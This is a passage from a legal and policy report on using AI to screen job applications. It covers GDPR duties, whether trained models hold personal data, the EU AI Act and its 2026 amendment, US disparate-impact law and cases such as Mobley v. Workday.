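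| Do qualified men and women reach the shortlist equally often? | Human resources and lawyers, with data scientists | Results by group, and a record of who was qualified |
| How small should ε be? | No obvious owner | Leakage tests, and accuracy for each group |

The work in the last row cannot be divided neatly between teams. The privacy team would like a small ε, while the recruiters want accurate scores. Somebody also has to check accuracy for small groups, because private training can reduce it more for them. If each team signs off only its own part, the employer could have a model that protects privacy and passes its security review but is too inaccurate to use for minority applicants.

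The teams' usual practices also conflict. A privacy team tends to delete the records of rejected applicants, but a fairness tester needs some of them to find out whom the model wrongly rejected. A security team likes to keep detailed logs, which the privacy team must protect and eventually erase. These conflicts are not hard to settle once the teams discuss them, but a standard that addresses only one team will not start that discussion.

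Responsibility is least clear after something goes wrong. A security team usually has a plan for a stolen password and someone on call to carry it out. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination will probably write to human resources, where nobody may know how to pause the model. More than 400 participants discussed AI incidents at a NIST workshop in May 2026. NIST's report on it, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), counts harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as incidents, as well as attacks. Its list of remaining work includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, and updating NIST's guidelines on incident response.

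## What privacy and discrimination law require beyond security

Employers can ignore voluntary frameworks, but they must obey data protection and discrimination law. The European Union's main law on personal data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK has kept a similar version since leaving. Security is one of the six principles in Article 5 of the GDPR. The others require organisations to use personal data lawfully, fairly, openly and only for stated purposes, to collect no more than they need, to keep it accurate, and to delete it when they no longer need it.

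Article 32 of the GDPR requires security measures that suit the risk, with encryption as one example, and covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems. An employer with good conventional controls has probably done most of what it requires. A regulator can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking Article 32. The maximum is twice as high for breaking the principles in Article 5.

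The GDPR also requires organisations to report serious data breaches to a regulator within 72 hours, but it defines a breach as a failure of security. If an authorised recruiter learns from the screening model that a past applicant had cancer, the employer probably has no breach to report, although it may have broken several other GDPR principles.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission oversees many of the largest technology companies in the EU. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) draws on five years of supervising AI projects. The observations on AI have headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for security.

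### Applying the GDPR to 10,000 applications

Applicants sent their letters to be considered for particular jobs, so training a model on them uses them for a new purpose. Unless the applicants consented or a law allows it, the employer must assess whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The GDPR lists five factors: the link between the purposes, the context of collection, the kind of data, the consequences for the applicants, and safeguards such as encryption. Encryption therefore counts in the employer's favour, but only under the last factor.

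The employer also needs a legal basis. Asking 10,000 past applicants for consent is impractical, so the employer would probably rely on its legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, describes three conditions for this basis in its *Opinion 28/2024* on AI models (2024). The organisation must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The last condition depends partly on what people reasonably expect. Someone who applied to be a warehouse supervisor three years ago would probably not expect her letter to help score other applicants.

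A job applicant's letter that mentions cancer treatment is harder to process lawfully because it contains information about health. Under the GDPR, health information is a special category of data, like information about ethnicity or religion, and organisations may not process it unless they meet one of the exceptions in Article 9. They cannot rely on legitimate interests alone, and although they can ask for explicit consent, the applicant may not feel free to refuse.

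Data minimisation means using only the data that a purpose requires. The employer could test whether it needs the cover letters by training one model with them and one without. If both predict equally well, the employer would struggle to justify using the letters. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) suggest filtering out unnecessary categories of data and replacing some real data with synthetic data. Both measures would also work for job applications.

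The accuracy principle covers facts about people. The draft guidelines recommend adding dates to data and checking it before training. A letter that accurately described the woman's illness three years ago could lead a model to tell a recruiter that she is still ill, which may be false. But the principle does little about biased decisions that the employer has recorded accurately.

Fairness is the GDPR principle closest to bias. Under recital 71, an introductory passage of the GDPR, organisations that profile people should use suitable statistical methods and prevent discriminatory effects. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding on their own, and the GDPR does not set a minimum impact ratio. Article 22 is binding and, with some exceptions, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with serious effects. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court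 of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning probably covers the model's scores if recruiters open only the applications that score 80 or more, even though a person signs the rejection emails.

Article 25 requires privacy by design, so the employer must build these principles into the system when planning it, taking account of cost and available technology. Planning is the natural stage to consider leaving out the letters or training with differential privacy. The law does not prescribe a value of ε, so the employer would have to defend the value it chose.

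People can also ask an organisation to erase their data, for instance when the organisation no longer needs the data or has used it unlawfully. If the woman asks, the employer can find and delete her application. Whether the employer also has to change the model depends on whether the model contains her personal data.

### Does a trained model contain personal data?

The EDPB's answer is that it depends on the model. Its opinion says that training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, as mathematical objects from which someone may be able to recover it. A regulator should accept that a model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely, given the means that someone is reasonably likely to use:

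- extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model
- obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or by accident

For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of it revealing personal data must be insignificant for every person in the training data. A model that revealed one applicant's illness and nothing about the other 9,999 would not meet this standard. Average results on extraction or membership tests are therefore weak evidence of anonymity.

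The EDPB does not regard a model as anonymous if its purpose is to answer questions about particular people in its training data. An assistant that the employer fine-tuned on personnel files so that managers could ask about their staff would therefore not count as anonymous.

Conventional controls help with this test. The EDPB says that regulators may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use, because fewer people can attack the internal model. However, regulators should also consider accidental disclosure of the model and what someone with direct access to it could do. The employer can also point to careful selection of sources, removal of unnecessary personal data, methods that reduce overfitting, and differential privacy, though none of this evidence is conclusive.

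Five months earlier, Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view. Its paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models do not store personal data. A model breaks the name Mia Müller into tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which refers to a person, and stores only how tokens relate to each other. The paper also rejects a comparison with encryption, because an encrypted file has a key that restores the original in full and a trained model has no such key.

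The Hamburg paper acknowledges that some fine-tuned models reproduce training data. It argues that extracting this data usually takes a deliberate attack, which requires expertise, money and a copy of the training data to check the results, and may be illegal. EU case law counts people as identifiable only through means that are lawful and do not take disproportionate effort.

The argument that tokens mean nothing on their own is not persuasive, because the same is true of the characters in a text file. What matters is whether the pieces come back in the right order, and commercial models have reproduced most of a novel. The argument that extraction takes too much effort is stronger, since nobody has shown that a recruiter could easily get one applicant's letter out of a fine-tuned model. But the employer could check the model's answers against the training data it already has, and accidental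 disclosure takes no effort. The Hamburg paper also covers only language models, so it would not settle the status of a simple scoring model in which one woman's application determined the weight on cancer treatment.

The two positions have different consequences for the employer.

| Situation | EDPB | Hamburg DPA |
|---|---|---|
| The woman asks for erasure | Her request can reach the model unless the model is anonymous | Her request covers training data, inputs and outputs, but not the model |
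| The employer trained its model unlawfully and goes on using it | A regulator decides case by case | Using the model can still be lawful |
| A supplier trained the model unlawfully and the employer uses it | The employer should have made appropriate checks first | The violation is the supplier's alone |

According to the EDPB, the GDPR does not apply to running a model that the developer has made truly anonymous, even if the original training was unlawful. New résumés that recruiters submit to the model would still be personal data.

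The EDPB's opinion, adopted by all the EU's regulators, carries more weight than a discussion paper from one German state, and later guidance has mostly followed it. In *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), France's regulator, the CNIL, sets out how to decide whether a model is subject to the GDPR. It accepts that models can be anonymous, but says the GDPR applies where someone could extract personal data by reasonably likely means. The regulation then covers the training data, the model and its use, according to *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR*. Germany's federal regulator, BfDI (2025), said when opening a consultation that language models can reproduce personal information word for word. Baden-Württemberg's regulator has said that numbers which encode data can identify a person, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance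 on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

Similarly, under the UK ICO's guidance on AI and data protection, an organisation that erases someone's training data does not normally have to delete the models trained on it, unless a model contains the data or someone could use the model to infer it. Some kinds of model, such as support vector machines, keep training records by design, so it is easy to tell whether they contain the data.

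The EDPB is also revising its general guidance on anonymity. Chatzitheodorou (2026), in *It's all 'relative'*, explains that under the draft the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is likely to use to identify people. The employer's model might then be personal data for the employer, because the employer holds the applications, but anonymous for a cloud company that only stores the weights. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026.

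### Copyright cases about weights

Courts have faced a similar question in copyright cases about whether weights contain a copy of a work. In November 2025, two courts answered it differently within a week of each other.

In England, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty argued that the model was an "infringing copy" brought into the UK. The High Court disagreed because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

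The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that the model's weights contained the lyrics, and that this was reproduction under copyright law even though the model stored them only as probabilities. OpenAI could appeal.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had outputs that matched the lyrics, whereas Getty's argument did not depend on showing that the model had memorised particular photographs. Both results fit the view that each model needs testing, and the Munich reasoning is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's argument from tokens.

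The comparison is limited because copyright protects the wording of a letter, while data protection law protects the facts in it. If the screening model's output reveals in different words that the woman had cancer, it has probably copied nothing, but it has disclosed personal data. A court could therefore rule that a model contains no copies without settling whether it contains personal data.

### The EU AI Act treats bias and security separately

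The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Under the Act, an employer that builds its own screening model is both a provider and a deployer, the Act's term for a user.

Article 10 covers data governance. Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires protection against data poisoning, inputs designed to fool a model, and attacks on confidentiality, which would include extracting training data.

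The division is not absolute, because Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs affect later training. That requirement would cover an employer that updates its model using interview results for candidates the model selected.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, treats security and bias separately (text reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A product that meets certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act automatically meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The employer could not rely on this rule to meet the bias requirements of Article 10.

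### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus mostly delays things. EU legislators adopted it on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for high-risk hiring software were due to apply. These are the main dates now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, apart from the main high-risk rules |
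| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

In December 2026, Article 10 does not yet oblige the employer to check its training data for bias. If the employer puts its model into use before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if the employer later makes significant changes to the model's design. It is unclear whether retraining on new applications would count. The GDPR and discrimination law apply in the meantime.

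One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard for high-risk systems has appeared, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has only given itself more time.

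That criticism of the dates is fair, but the Omnibus also made a useful change for bias testing. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that bias can also come from how deployers use a system. The permission already applies, a year before the duty to look for bias in hiring software takes effect.

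The conditions are strict. Before the amendment passed, the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor recommended keeping the test of strict necessity, as National Law Review reports, and the final text does so. An organisation that uses Article 4a must also:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- limit reuse and apply strong security, including pseudonymisation
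- control and document access, so that only authorised people see the data
- keep the data from other parties
- delete it once the organisation has corrected the bias or the retention period ends

The law therefore requires conventional controls for bias testing that uses data on ethnicity or health. The third and fourth conditions fit with having a small testing team hold the answers apart from the applications. But Article 4a's ban on access by other parties seems to rule out giving ethnicity data to an outside auditor, even though New York City requires one. The duty to delete also makes repeated testing harder, because an employer that corrects a gap in March may want the same data in September to check whether the gap has returned.

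Sex and age are not special categories under the GDPR, so the employer does not need Article 4a to compare men with women. It needs only an ordinary legal basis and must follow the usual principles.

### Disparate impact in the United States

US federal law forbids two kinds of discrimination in hiring. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. European law has a concept similar to disparate impact, called indirect discrimination.

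Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. A claim has three stages. Suppose the screening model shortlists 50% of group A and 20% of group B. The applicants must first show that using the model causes this gap. The employer can then defend the model by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Evidence that 80% of the shortlist is qualified would help. The applicants can still win if they identify an alternative that serves the employer as well with less effect on group B, and the employer refuses to adopt it.

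The 1991 law also forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The separate cut-offs for groups A and B in the earlier example would therefore be illegal if the groups were ethnic groups. An employer has to look instead for a change that applies to everyone, such as ignoring employment gaps.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Justice Department has since attacked the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Disparate impact remains part of Title VII, because only Congress or the courts can remove it, and applicants can still sue. But they will get less federal help, which matters because rejected applicants rarely have the data to show a gap between groups.

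States and cities have gone the other way:

- **New York City** requires the yearly bias test. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the penalties at up to $1,500 per violation per day. The law sets no minimum impact ratio.
- **Illinois** has forbidden employers since January 2026 to use AI in hiring that has a discriminatory effect, or to use postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. Employers must also tell people that they use AI.
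- **California** has applied its employment discrimination rules explicitly to automated decision systems since October 2025. Courts can consider whether an employer tested for bias, and employers must keep the relevant records for four years.
- **Connecticut** has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would require employers to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI. The legislature postponed it once, and as of March 2026 it was still expected to take effect at the end of June (HR Dive, 2026). A December 2025 executive order criticised the Colorado law and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

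California's four-year retention rule is in tension with the European principle of deleting data early. An employer that hires in both places may need to keep the same model's records for a different period in each.

### Mobley v. Workday

An important test of these laws is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company for discrimination by race, age and disability, saying that employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the complaint says that Workday's tools reflect employers' biases and rely "on biased training data". The complaint does not allege a break-in or a leak.

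In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the legal standard for this step was low.

Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Judge Lin rejected this in March 2026, according to HR Dive, but dismissed the disability claim of one plaintiff, a cancer survivor, because it gave no facts about how the software disadvantaged disabled people. The amended complaint alleges that the tools used employment gaps, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment, which often accompany illnesses such as cancer. The screening model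 in the hiring example marks people down in almost exactly the same way. In June the judge also let claims under California's discrimination law go ahead nationwide (Miller, 2026, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*).

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and refuse wider classes that could include millions of people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000, and that employers choose which features to switch on. It also says plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that did not.

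The last point is weaker than it sounds, because most people who apply for hundreds of jobs get mostly rejections and silence. A comparison of interview rates would be better evidence. The other arguments are more serious. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained in the case did not include it. Workday told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use or identify protected characteristics. That does not rule out proxies, as the netball example showed, but nobody can measure the gap between age groups without applicants' ages.

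The court has not decided whether Workday's software discriminates. The hearing on both motions is on 9 March 2027.

### Cases without a breach

In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a case brought by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). According to the EEOC, the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant discovered this by applying twice with different birth dates. The software followed a fixed rule, so the case did not test the law on models that learn a bias from data.

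In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle the state attorney general's allegations that it had failed to test its lending model for disparate impact. The model used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which the attorney general said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

European regulators have used data protection law for the same purpose. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its handling of childcare benefits, although nobody had stolen the data. The tax administration had used applicants' nationality in a system that automatically rated applications by risk, which the regulator called discriminatory.

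Complaints about the collection and use of data for AI have had more mixed results. The UK's ICO fined the face recognition company Clearview AI about £7.5 million in 2022 for collecting pictures of people from the internet without a lawful reason. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, ruling that the case was outside the ICO's jurisdiction. In October 2025 a higher tribunal sided with the ICO and sent the case back. In a preliminary ruling in May 2025, a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users. It accepted that Meta could rely on its legitimate interests as a legal basis.

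Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) took X to court in August 2024 over its use of people's posts to train the chatbot Grok. The case ended within a month, when X agreed not to use posts it had collected from EU users between May and August. The day the case ended, the DPC asked the EDPB for its opinion on AI models. It opened an inquiry into Grok's training in 2025, and in December 2026 it said in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that it had been in talks with several global technology companies about AI agents and model training.

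In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' photos to develop face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The FTC required the company to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with customers' photos.
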